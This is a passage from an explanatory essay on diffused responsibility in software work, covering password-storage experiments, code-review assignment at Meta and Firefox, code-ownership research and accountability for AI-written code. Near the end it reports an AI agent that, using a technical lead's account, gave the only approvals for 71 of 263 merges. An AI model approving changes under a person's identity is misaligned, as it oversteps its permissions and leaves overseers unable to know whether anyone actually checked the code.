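In the interviews with AI engineers, the translation engineer thought that the client had final responsibility. The participants gave similar explanations. One student without the instruction said that at a real company they would have gone to a supervisor, because "there is definitely another person that understood these kinds of things." Another would have added protection for a security company "because they would have minded." Ten of the freelancers, including some with the instruction, said that the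 client should put security in the task description. One of them replied to the request for secure storage with "I cannot find it in requirements" and asked for another €20.

Others had not thought about security at all. One student saw the job as putting information into tables and noticed the omission only while filling out the final questionnaire.

### How often the instruction wasn't enough

The instruction did more to make programmers attempt secure password storage than to make them achieve it. In the 2019 study, eight of the 21 freelancers with the instruction failed to hash the passwords at first. Three of them stored plain text, and the other five used encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse, or Base64, which only rewrites text in different characters. Another eight hashed the passwords but scored below 6 points, five of them because they used MD5, an outdated function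 that lets attackers test billions of guesses quickly. Five freelancers with the instruction reached 6 points, compared with two without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A direct request afterwards had a similarly limited effect. Naiakshina and colleagues asked 18 freelancers to resubmit, and 12 then hashed the passwords, but only four reached 6 points. One freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes.

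Freelancers did better in 2024, when almost half of those told to store passwords securely reached 6 points on the first try. AI assistants may have helped, since they often supplied good code to copy. Among freelancers told both to use AI and to store passwords securely, those who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't. But seven people in that group ignored the instruction to use AI, and six of them also stored passwords in plain text. Some of AI's apparent benefit may therefore arise because people who follow one instruction tend to follow another.

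### Writing a specification first

A client could also get programmers to think before they code, without mentioning security. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 programmers to write a short piece of code to store a password. First, 61 of them had to write a specification of how the storage should work, in any form they liked. The other 77 could start coding at once.

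The programmers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 points out of 7, and the others averaged 0.47. About 44% of the first group earned any points, compared with 34% of the second. Only two people reached 6 points, both after writing a specification. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.024 suggests, because that value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05.

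Some participants recognized the danger only when Hallett and colleagues asked afterwards which threats they had considered. One had stored the password in plain text but then described a method that would have scored at least 3 points. Writing a specification may help by giving people time to reconsider, though most participants who wrote one still scored zero.

### The ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it serves that purpose. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to choose what they would do in 11 scenarios, which involved matters such as reporting problems,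 collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

About half of the participants read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among either students or professionals. Since both groups had read that the company cared about ethics, the experiment tested what the code adds to that message, not whether ethical reminders have any effect.

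One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. About 43% of professionals who saw the code of ethics said they would build such software, compared with 38% of those who didn't. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to well-known cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But they didn't control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

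#### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a single scenario had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 27 percentage points or more (assuming answers split roughly evenly). For the students, the difference had to be about 35 points. If the code of ethics moved 10% of professionals from one answer to the other, one scenario would detect this less than a fifth of the time. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group, and correcting for testing 11 scenarios raises these requirements further.

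The experiment therefore can't rule out a small or moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not. With two samples and 11 scenarios, at least one gap that large would appear by chance about four times in ten, so it is weak evidence that the code influenced choices.

In the password experiments, however, the instruction raised the share of people who hashed passwords by at least 43 percentage points in every study. McNamara and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size, so low statistical power doesn't explain why their results differ.

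#### What people say and what they do

The code-of-ethics experiment measured what people said they would do, and the password studies show how unreliable such statements can be. Thirty of the freelancers in 2019 said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code. In 2024, 31 of the 40 freelancers with the instruction said they would have done the same without it. Only six of the 40 without the instruction hashed the passwords at first. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, most of those 31 were probably wrong about themselves.

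A code might still affect behavior in ways that a questionnaire can't show. Each scenario presented participants with an ethical problem, so the study couldn't test whether a code helps people notice one. In the password task, noticing the problem was much of the difficulty. A code could also give an engineer grounds to refuse a manager's order, especially if the employer enforced it. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect. They also cite Harrington's study of computer misuse at work, which found that codes had little influence and that people's tendency to deny responsibility had more.

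### Why specific instructions work

Perhaps the password instruction worked because it made security the programmer's responsibility. But it could also have supplied information, signaled what the client wanted, or directed attention to a neglected risk. (The experiment in which people agreed to watch a stranger's belongings likewise combined several possible causes.)

Lack of knowledge explains little of the difference between people who tried to protect passwords and those who didn't. The instruction didn't explain how to protect a password, and six of the ten students who didn't receive it in 2017 could explain salting afterwards. In the study by Yardim and colleagues, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a good hashing method, to one student, who copied everything in the answer except the bcrypt recommendation. Knowledge matters more for how well people protect passwords, as the freelancers who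 relied on Base64 show.

Explicit instructions work more by drawing attention to an issue than by assigning a duty. In a pilot for the 2017 study, some students without the instruction went back and protected the passwords after reading questions about secure storage in the final survey, although nobody had given them a new duty. But noticing the issue isn't always enough. In 2019, one freelancer asked the researchers whether to store the passwords securely, then submitted code that stored them in plain text before the researchers could reply.

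That freelancer was apparently waiting to learn what the client wanted, an explanation that also fits the student who would have done more for a security company. But "it wasn't in the requirements" can mean either "the client doesn't care" or "this isn't my job." It isn't possible to tell from the interviews which was meant, and none of the studies measured how responsible people felt while they worked.

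Other evidence suggests that responsibility is not the whole explanation. Hallett and colleagues told every participant that writing the login system was their task and that their boss trusted their judgment. Two-thirds of those who went straight to coding still scored zero. They failed to protect the passwords even though they had sole responsibility for the component and no colleague to rely on. The instruction most plausibly worked mainly by making people notice the risk and showing them that the client cared about it. It remains unknown whether assigning responsibility adds anything.

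### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could find out by hiring freelancers to write the clinic's booking application. Each would believe that another freelancer was writing the connector. The model would use the new date format, so a trial booking would reveal the fault. The researcher would then give each freelancer one of six briefs at random:

| Brief | Contents | What it tests |
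|---|---|---|
| Plain | A description of the application | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Reminder | The plain brief, plus a remark that model updates can affect dates | Attention |
| Method | The reminder, plus steps for making a trial booking | Information |
| Request | The method, plus a statement that the clinic wants a trial booking before launch | The client's wishes |
| Yours | The request, plus "You are responsible for making it" | Responsibility |
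| Theirs | The request, plus "The other freelancer is responsible for making it" | Responsibility given to someone else |

Comparing each of the first five briefs with the one above it would show the effect of the added sentence. The "Theirs" brief is necessary because freelancers might also take "You are responsible" to mean that the clinic cares more about the test. If responsibility itself matters, freelancers given the "Yours" brief should make more trial bookings than those given the "Request" brief, and those given the "Theirs" brief should make fewer.

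The researcher should record how responsible the freelancers felt, whether they made the trial booking, and whether the finished application booked the right day. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who made the trial booking, with 80% power, would take about 93 people per brief, or 558 in all. Paying them €200 each would alone cost more than €110,000, which may be why researchers have settled for simpler comparisons.

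### A specific duty for the booking assistant

"Everyone must take reasonable care that the assistant is safe" is a general duty that each of the three companies could honestly believe it had met. "Test the assistant after updates" is better but, like "store the passwords securely," doesn't specify what is required. An engineer could check that the assistant answers politely and never open the calendar, much as some freelancers thought Base64 was secure.

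A more useful instruction would tell a named engineer at the clinic what to do, when, and what counts as success. After each model update, and before patients use the new version, the engineer would make a trial booking and check that the calendar shows the requested day. If it doesn't, the clinic would take the assistant offline until someone has found the cause. Research on code ownership could address whether a team could handle this duty as effectively as one person.

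The engineer can follow this instruction only after hearing of an update, so the provider's engineers need a specific duty to announce each update before it takes effect. The tool builder's engineers could have a duty to run the connector against the new version and report any date that changes during conversion.

Specific instructions cover only the risks their authors thought of. A trial booking would catch an appointment on the wrong day but not an assistant that reveals another patient's name. Nobody would carefully read a list of every conceivable fault, and Hallett and colleagues warn that constant prompts about security can wear developers down. The clinic could keep the list short and also ask its engineers to write down, before each update, what else might change. The specification experiment suggests this would help a little.

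## Ownership by one person or by a group

Ownership is a standing assignment that makes a person or group responsible for a component or task until someone reassigns it, whereas a request to review a single code change ends with the review. If the clinic tells an engineer to make a trial booking after each model update, somebody still has to do it next year, when that engineer may have changed jobs.

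Being the named owner of code, having written most of it, and feeling that it is one's own are three different things. The clinic's staff directory might name one engineer as owner of the booking application, although a contractor who has since left wrote most of it, and the colleague who once spent a weekend repairing it cares about it most. A manager can name an owner in a minute but can't make that person feel ownership, and learning the code takes months.

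People can feel that code belongs both to them and to their team. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) cites a study of Microsoft developers in which 72% felt personal ownership and 92% felt team ownership, so most must have felt both.

### Naming one reviewer at Meta

At Meta, at least one other engineer has to accept a code change before it goes live. The author can ask a particular person or a whole team to review it, and may choose a team because any member would do or because they don't know who is best suited. Each member can then assume that a colleague will review the change, much like the students at the intercom.

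In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy on 12,500 code authors, randomly split into two equal groups. In one group, review requests to a team went only to the team. In the other, Meta's software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three its recommendation system ranked highest. Assigning a person cut the time in review by 11.6%. This measure includes the time a change waits for a reviewer but not the time its author spends reworking it.

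To check that named reviewers weren't approving changes without reading them, the researchers also measured how long reviewers spent looking at each change, and found no significant difference (p = 0.37). One engineer complained that the new assignments would take time away from other work, so the researchers also checked changes that already had a named reviewer, and those reviews had not become significantly slower. Meta then extended the practice to all requests that named only a team.

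Meta assigned authors at random, so the trial is good evidence that adding a name caused the faster reviews, but it is weaker evidence of why. Rigby and colleagues attribute the result to the bystander effect, though they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. The software also picked people who were likely to respond. Its rankings depended mostly on how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes and on how many reviews the candidate had been assigned. Having written code in the files concerned had an importance of less than 5%. Meta would also have had to name random team members to separate the effect of naming someone from the effect of naming someone suitable.

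The trial shows that people acted sooner. It didn't count the bugs that reviewers missed, so acting sooner may or may not have made the software safer.

### Group requests at Firefox

Developers who change the Firefox browser can also ask either a person or a group to review their work. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,318 changes by how soon reviewers accepted each one and whether it later caused a regression, a fault in something that used to work. The first requests went only to individuals for 62.7% of the changes and only to groups for 33.2%.

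Group requests were associated with fewer regressions than individual requests, with an odds ratio of 0.70 after adjustment for factors such as the size of the change, the team and the author's record. Overall, 25.6% of changes caused a regression. For a change with that risk under an individual request, the odds ratio implies a risk of 19.4% under a group request.

Review speed hardly differed by type of request. Reviewers accepted changes about three and a half hours sooner after a group request, but the type of request accounted for only 0.04% of what the statistical model explained, compared with 47% for the number of times the author revised the change.

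| | Meta | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the type of request | Chance | Authors and automatic rules |
| What the study compared | A team alone, and a team plus one recommended person | A group, and one or more individuals |
| Speed | 11.6% less time in review with a named person | Almost no difference |
| Later faults | Not measured | Odds 30% lower with a group |

### Why the results differ

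The Firefox changes that went to groups may have been safer even before review. Automatic rules, many of which depend on the files a change touches, made 18.6% of the requests and strongly favored groups. Kucera and colleagues adjusted for the team but not for each file, so groups could have been reviewing code that was already more stable. Faults in recent changes may also remain undiscovered, which would make group requests look safer than they were if such requests had become more common over time.

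The researchers tested several other explanations. Groups didn't supply more reviewers, since both types of request averaged 1.16 completed reviews. Neither the amount of discussion, the authors' experience, nor whether they worked for Mozilla accounted for the difference. The researchers think the most plausible remaining explanation is that group members choose their own reviews. Someone who picks a change from a shared list probably has the time and knowledge to review it, while an author may ask the wrong person.

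The habits of Mozilla's groups could also explain why nobody seemed to wait for somebody else. In a focus group, developers said that some teams delete the group's review request once a member has taken it, so that others don't spend time on it. Ownership of the change then passes from the group to that member. Other teams leave the request in place so that more people can look at the change. If Meta's teams had no similar way to claim a review, adding a name would have helped them more.

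Research on waiting lines suggests that two effects may have canceled out at Mozilla. In theory a shared line is faster, because whoever is free can take the next job. Field studies often find that separate lines do better, partly because workers feel more responsible for jobs assigned to them. An author who asks a group instead of one busy expert can get help from whoever is free, but the group's members may feel less responsible for the job.

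The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The Meta trial deserves more weight on speed because it used random assignment, at least for teams like Meta's. Only the Firefox study has evidence on faults, and it didn't examine Meta's arrangement, in which the whole team still receives the request and one member is also assigned the job. A trial could measure faults directly. Detecting a fall in the regression rate from 25.6% to 23.6% with 80% power would take about 7,300 changes in each group, or more if changes by the same author tend to be similar. Firefox developers complete enough changes for both groups in about half a year.

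### Counting who wrote the code

A review request lasts for days, but most research on code ownership covers months or years of work on a component. It usually measures ownership by who wrote the code, because software teams record every change and its author.

Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied the programs, shared libraries and drivers that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). They called anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component a minor contributor. Components with many minor contributors had more faults before and after release, while components with one dominant contributor had fewer. In one of their examples, which Bacchelli reproduces in *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, 17 engineers changed a library 918 times during development. The most active made 379 of the changes (41%), and 12 were minor contributors. The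 same researchers, including Gall and Devanbu, had earlier found a similar relationship in Eclipse and Firefox, reported in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), but its strength varied with how each project was developed.

Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code ownership in open-source software*, repeated the analysis on seven Java projects and found a much weaker link. Large modules tend to have both more contributors and more faults. In the logging tool Log4J, the number of faults in a package of code correlated at 0.53 with the number of minor contributors, but at 0.90 with the package's size. Adjusting for size reduced the correlation with minor contributors to 0.38, which could have arisen by chance.

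The 5% threshold was also a poor fit for these projects. It makes sense for a library with 918 changes, but a module with fewer than 20 can't have a minor contributor, because even one change is more than 5% of the total. Two of the seven projects had no minor contributors in the release the researchers studied. In five of the seven, a single "hero" had made most of the changes to a typical package.

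The same group, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, then examined seven other open-source projects and identified the bug fixes by hand. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (2015) reports that this time they found a link between ownership and faults, but that ownership mattered little compared with a module's size, number of recent changes and number of developers.

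Greiler and colleagues returned to Microsoft and looked at individual files and folders in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. In all four products, files in which one person had made a larger share of the changes tended to have fewer bugs. The researchers also trained a program to flag buggy files from ownership data alone. Typically 74% of the files it flagged contained a bug, but it found only 38% of the buggy files.

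They also report that weakly owned files, in which nobody had made at least half of the changes, averaged six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of ownership. If a file has only two contributors, one must have made at least half of the changes, so a weakly owned file needs at least three contributors and three changes. Most files had only one or two contributors, and some had changed only once, which gave them fewer chances to acquire a bug. The number of changes doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because a program given only that number for each file made much worse predictions.

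People can also know a component well without having written any of it. Patanamon Thongtanunam and colleagues counted reviewers as well as authors in *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* (2016), a study of six releases of the open-source systems Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of a module's developers had reviewed some of its changes but written none. Modules were more likely to have faults after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise.

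Results differed again at Brightsquid, a Canadian maker of health care communication software. In *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), Umme Ayman Koana and colleagues reviewed 79 papers on ownership, only three of which had published both their code and their data, and repeated earlier analyses on nine Brightsquid projects. Bugs were not strongly linked to the number of minor contributors or the total number of developers. They were strongly linked to the number of major contributors, contrary to earlier research. Brightsquid might therefore have gained nothing by keeping minor contributors out on the basis of the Windows findings.

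### Responsibility or expertise

These correlations are weak evidence about responsibility because they come from counts of changes and reviews, which give some idea of who knew the code but don't show who felt responsible or whom a manager had named as owner. Bird and colleagues expected minor contributors to make more mistakes because they had less expertise. They also thought a dominant contributor would help by giving everyone else one person to ask. Even a conscientious newcomer can break unfamiliar code, so lack of expertise could explain the faults without any diffusion of responsibility.

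Faults may also increase the number of contributors, because many people will have to work on a component that keeps breaking. Greiler and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving bug fixes out of their ownership measures, but difficult code may also need more changes of other kinds.

Code by a single author is not always safer. Rahman and Devanbu, whom Foucault and colleagues cite, examined individual lines and found that the code behind bugs was strongly associated with a single developer's contribution. A second person working on that code might have noticed the mistake.

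A named owner could reduce faults that occur because everyone leaves the work to someone else, even if the owner wrote none of the code. If faults come from lack of knowledge, naming an inexperienced engineer as owner won't prevent them, but review by an expert might. Researchers could use company reorganizations to tell these causes apart, because a component can suddenly get a new owner while the people who understand it stay the same. If faults rose only after those people left, lost knowledge would be the better explanation.

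### Shared ownership and ownership by nobody

Supporters of Extreme Programming, a way of organizing software work, favor collective ownership, in which any member of a team may change any of its code. One advantage is that someone else can step in when an engineer is away. Suppose one engineer at the clinic owns the trial booking and is away on a tenth of working days. If the provider updates its model 12 times a year, there is a 72% chance that at least one update will arrive while the engineer is away. With a deputy who is also away a tenth of the time, independently of the owner, the chance that at least one update will arrive while both are away falls to 11%. It would be higher if they tended to take their holidays at the same time.

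Sharing also spreads knowledge. Senior Mozilla developers told Kucera and colleagues that without group requests the same few experts would get most of the reviews, which would overload them and keep newer colleagues from learning. When Greiler and colleagues studied Microsoft's Office team, the team discouraged strong ownership. Its engineers worked on many different files, but an expert in the area always heard about a change and approved it.

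The Office engineers were worried when the researchers showed them files that, to their surprise, several people had been changing at the same time, but they weren't worried about files they knew were shared. Greiler and colleagues conclude that collective ownership, in which a group has clear responsibilities, is different from non-ownership, in which many people change the code and nobody answers for its quality. The number of contributors can be the same in both cases. The clinic could tell them apart by asking each engineer who would investigate a wrong booking tomorrow. The group has an arrangement if every engineer gives the same answer, even if it is "whoever is on duty," but not if each of them names someone else.

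A single owner doesn't have to consult anyone about who will act. Other teams also know whom to ask, and one person can keep the design consistent. But work stops when the owner is busy, and colleagues may never learn the code. Greiler and colleagues therefore advise teams to find an owner for code with unclear accountability, but they don't suggest that only the owner should change it. The owner could instead review other people's changes.

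A team can combine many of the advantages of individual and group ownership by sharing knowledge while putting one person in charge at a time, for example through a weekly rota. Adding a deputy need not diffuse responsibility again if a rule defines exactly when the deputy takes over. In the Meta trial, too, the team kept the request when one member received the assignment.

Always choosing the most knowledgeable person would overload them, which sharing the work prevents. In a separate trial, Rigby and colleagues moved less busy reviewers up the list of suggestions. Developers submitting changes accepted some of these reviewers but skipped those who didn't know enough, and they chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes, down from 30%. Picking at random from the best three candidates, as in the trial with teams, is a simple compromise.

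### Who owns code that AI wrote

Developers still think a person should answer for a change that a coding agent writes. In a survey in August and September 2026, Ververs and colleagues asked whether developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes. The 171 respondents who used coding agents overwhelmingly agreed, as did the 69 who didn't.

That principle leaves open what the owner must do, and the four early adopters whose writings Ververs and colleagues studied had different views on it. Armin Ronacher held that a developer can't transfer ownership, whoever writes the code. For Simon Willison, ownership meant delivering code that the developer had proved to work. Mitchell Hashimoto exercised ownership through a final human judgment before release, while Peter Steinberger did so by looking after the overall design and checking selected parts. Under Steinberger's approach, perhaps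 nobody would ever read the code that passes dates to the clinic's connector. Willison's approach would require a working demonstration, but a demonstration made before the model update wouldn't reveal the problem with the new date format.

It is also unclear which developer should be accountable. One engineer asks the agent for the change, another may approve it, and a third maintains it two years later. Even if all three agree that "developers" are accountable, each can expect another to check the code. A team could avoid this by having whoever submits the change own it until the component's owner accepts it.

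Agents also weaken the link between authorship and expertise. An engineer whose name is on 90% of the changes to a component would be a strong owner by the measures used for Windows, even if an agent wrote all of those changes and the engineer read only a few. The problem could grow as people delegate more of the thinking. The early adopters kept planning to themselves in 2025, but agent users in the 2026 survey treated it as shared work. Newman and colleagues' respondents also met more authors who couldn't explain their own changes. A manager choosing an owner for such code would learn more from asking candidates to explain how it fails than from counting their changes.

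### Failures between components

A company can assign an owner to every component and still have failures that nobody owns. GitHub lets a team list owners for particular files and folders, and it automatically requests their review of any changes there. At the clinic, such a list could cover the model's instructions, the screens that patients see and the code that calls the connector. But it wouldn't give anyone ownership of the requirement that the calendar show the day the patient asked for, because that requirement doesn't belong to any one file or folder. The provider and the tool builder would have their own lists, but neither list would include the clinic's calendar.

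Boundaries between components often fall where people communicate least. The computer scientist Melvin Conway observed in 1968 that organizations design systems that mirror their own lines of communication. In an example that Bacchelli retells, a team of five built a compiler that worked in five steps, and a team of three built one that worked in three. According to a summary that Bacchelli reproduces, a 2006 study of a large software project by Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues found that the people who needed to coordinate changed often and were frequently on different teams. Work went faster when people communicated with those they needed to coordinate with. A fixed list of owners can't reflect these changes.

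Engineers within one company can fix a mismatch between components by changing one that belongs to another team. Bird and colleagues give the example of a developer who has to edit another team's library to fix media playback in Internet Explorer. The developer then counts as a minor contributor to that library. A manager who banned minor contributions to reduce faults could stop the person who noticed a mismatch from fixing it. The clinic's engineers have fewer options, since they can usually only change their own application or ask a supplier for help.

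To own the whole booking, from the patient's request to the entry in the calendar, an engineer at the clinic would need several things that a job title doesn't provide:

| What the owner needs | Who can provide it |
|---|---|
| A definition of failure, such as any booking on a day the patient didn't ask for | The clinic |
| Time to make trial bookings and a test calendar to make them in | The clinic |
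| Notice of each update, and the old version for long enough to test the new one | The model provider and the tool builder |
| A record of what the model requested and what the connector booked | The clinic's application for the requests, and the connector or calendar for the bookings |
| A person at each supplier who has to answer questions | The model provider and the tool builder |
| Authority to take the assistant offline without waiting for a supplier to accept fault | The clinic's director |

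The clinic is the natural place for this owner because its staff can see both the patient's request and the calendar. The clinic can arrange half of the items in the table alone, but a small customer may be unable to get advance notice or a named contact from a large model provider. A tool builder that serves hundreds of clinics would have more influence and could make one set of trial bookings for all of them. The tool builder would then own the path from model to calendar, and each clinic would only have to check its own settings and instructions. The companies would have to write down where each owner's part ends to avoid creating another joint that nobody owns.

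A working group with members from all three companies could combine what each knows about dates. But if nobody in the group had the job of making the trial booking, the group would be like a team at Meta that receives a review request with no name on it. The group would have to choose one person, and that person's employer would have to give them time to do it. An owner without the time, the information and the authority to stop the assistant couldn't prevent wrong bookings and would mainly be someone to blame for them.

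## Accountability, sanctions and blame

An engineer can own the clinic's trial bookings for years without anyone asking how they went. Accountability adds an audience the engineer must answer to, such as the clinic's director, a colleague, a regulator or a court. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in calling this audience a forum.

The forum also needs a standard to judge the engineer by. The standard can apply to the engineer's work, such as making a trial booking after every update, or to its result, such as no patient being booked on the wrong day. An engineer can meet either standard and fail the other.

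### Judging the decision or the result

People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In their 1999 review of psychological experiments, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People reason most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they can't guess. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, cares more about the reasoning than about any particular result, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. A director therefore gains little by asking "You did test it, didn't you?" after a release, because the question reveals the desired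 answer and the team has already acted.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which people who had to justify their process searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to persist with a failing investment than people who had to justify their results. The paper gives two reasons to be cautious about these findings. Participants usually didn't know which procedures the evaluator preferred, so they had to think for themselves, whereas employees often know the approved procedure and can follow it even when it is defective. The experimenters also often interviewed people in the process groups about their reasoning, while some people in the outcome groups received only a bonus for good results, so feeling respected may explain part of the difference.

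A longer test gave the opposite result. In 2014 and 2015, 1,850 volunteers in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency answered up to 137 questions over ten months about political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Researchers randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy (outcome accountability), good forecasting practice (process accountability), or both equally. On an error scale from 0 to 2, where always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, the groups' averaged forecasts scored 0.28 under outcome accountability, 0.30 under the mixture and 0.33 under process accountability. The gap between outcome and process accountability grew over time, although it was small for individual forecasters. People under process accountability wrote more persuasive explanations, which led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6% of the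 time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group.

The forecasters got feedback on their accuracy about three times a month, but engineers who guard against rare failures may wait years for comparable feedback. Suppose a careful engineer has a 1% chance of a serious booking failure each month and a careless one has a 3% chance. Over a year, about 11 of 100 careful engineers and 31 of 100 careless ones would have at least one failure. A director who punished everyone with a failure would punish 11 careful engineers and miss 69 careless ones. The director would learn much more by checking whether each engineer made the trial bookings, as long as the bookings were real tests and not just entries on a checklist.

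The audience's wishes can also distort what people report. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. The experiment found that accountability could lead people to emphasize information acceptable to those they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. An engineer whose director wants to release the assistant on Friday may likewise dwell on the tests that passed.

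Accountability can make people check automated systems more carefully, but telling them they are accountable may not be enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students in a flight simulation relied less blindly on an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier simulator study that Mosier led, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

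### What makes engineers feel accountable

In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, Alami and Ernst (2024) interviewed 12 software engineers and found two main sources of felt accountability. Employers create it through performance reviews, bonuses and promotions, and it also develops within teams from colleagues' expectations and engineers' own standards. Alami and Ernst suggest that accountability from within teams could be as effective as accountability created by employers, though 12 interviews can't establish that.

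Alami, Jensen and Ernst added four interviews for *Accountability in Code Review* (2025) and looked more closely at engineers' own motives. The engineers spoke of personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and reputation. One wanted a good enough reputation to be safely outside the bottom 20% of the team in case the company cut a fifth of its developers.

The researchers then held four focus groups with 23 engineers, who reviewed code together. Their sense of accountability seemed to become shared once a review began. A reviewer who had approved a change said, "I'm also on the line at that point." This could be the reverse of diffusion, if author and reviewer each feel fully answerable for the code. But people may describe themselves as more conscientious in front of colleagues than they are alone. Also, in the circuit-board experiment, participants who felt as responsible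 as others still missed more defects.

In the second half of each session, the engineers discussed reviews that ChatGPT had written of their own code. Several were impressed but did not feel accountable to ChatGPT. One took its reviews less seriously than a coworker's because "you cannot hold the model accountable." Another observed that the engineer would now be the only person responsible, and a third expected less accountability because no reputation was at stake. Losing the human reviewer could make engineers more careful, because they can't leave faults for a colleague to catch, but it could also make them less careful, because they have no colleague to impress. The discussions don't show which effect is stronger, since nobody measured the quality of the code that engineers wrote for each kind of reviewer.

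*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 20 engineers to compare code reviews by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews were easier to take emotionally but could require more mental effort, because they were long and sometimes missed the context. With ChatGPT as the reviewer, accountability depended more on the engineer's own standards. Both studies used models that are now old. A better model might understand the context, but it still couldn't share the consequences of a failure.

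Engineers also want to know who will answer for AI-written code before they spend time reviewing it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Most said they would not reject a change just because AI wrote it. Their willingness to review it depended on whether an identifiable person could explain it, answer questions and maintain it once it was accepted. These are stated intentions, and reviewers under pressure may be less selective.

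### Requiring a senior engineer's approval

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that a senior engineer would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. GeekWire describes a similar dispute over whether Amazon's coding tools caused outages at its cloud division.

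Amazon tightened some of its controls, according to press reports. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites an internal note in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day program for 335 critical systems in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews. None of these reports gives a measured effect. Even a drop in outages would be hard to attribute to the program, because it followed an unusually bad period and outages might have declined anyway.

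Open-source projects have adopted similar rules more openly. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, 118 of which had AI policies. 74% of those policies required a human to be involved in contributions. In another study they cite, projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. But projects that write such policies may already review code more carefully than others.

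A rule requiring senior approval can easily create more work than senior engineers can do. Suppose one senior engineer approves the work of eight colleagues, each of whom submits five agent-written changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews would take ten hours a day. The engineer would have to delay the changes, read them less carefully or get help from an agent.

At one start-up, an AI agent using the technical lead's account gave the only approvals for 71 of the 263 merges that required approval, according to Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub's assistant, Copilot, can now approve changes as well as review them.

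A recorded approval may therefore be weak evidence that a person checked the code. Farrag and Saber examined 121 documents from AI coding tools, their providers and the platforms on which they operate. The terms of Cursor, a coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but according to its documentation, the product can do the evaluation itself and record an approval. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that would record whether users had done the required checks. They also distinguish software that requires a check from software that ensures a person does it. At the clinic, a useful approval record would name the engineer and include the trial booking's requested date and calendar entry.

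Meta has instead removed human approval from some changes. The software-research company DX describes a system that automatically reviews selected low- and medium-risk changes and has deployed more than 331,000 of them. Engineers later reversed these changes about a third as often as other changes, and the automatically reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. The comparison is unequal because Meta sends riskier changes to people, but it does suggest that a company can reserve its senior engineers' attention for the changes that most need it.

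### Personal penalties in banking

The UK Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, is a much stronger form of individual accountability. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably.

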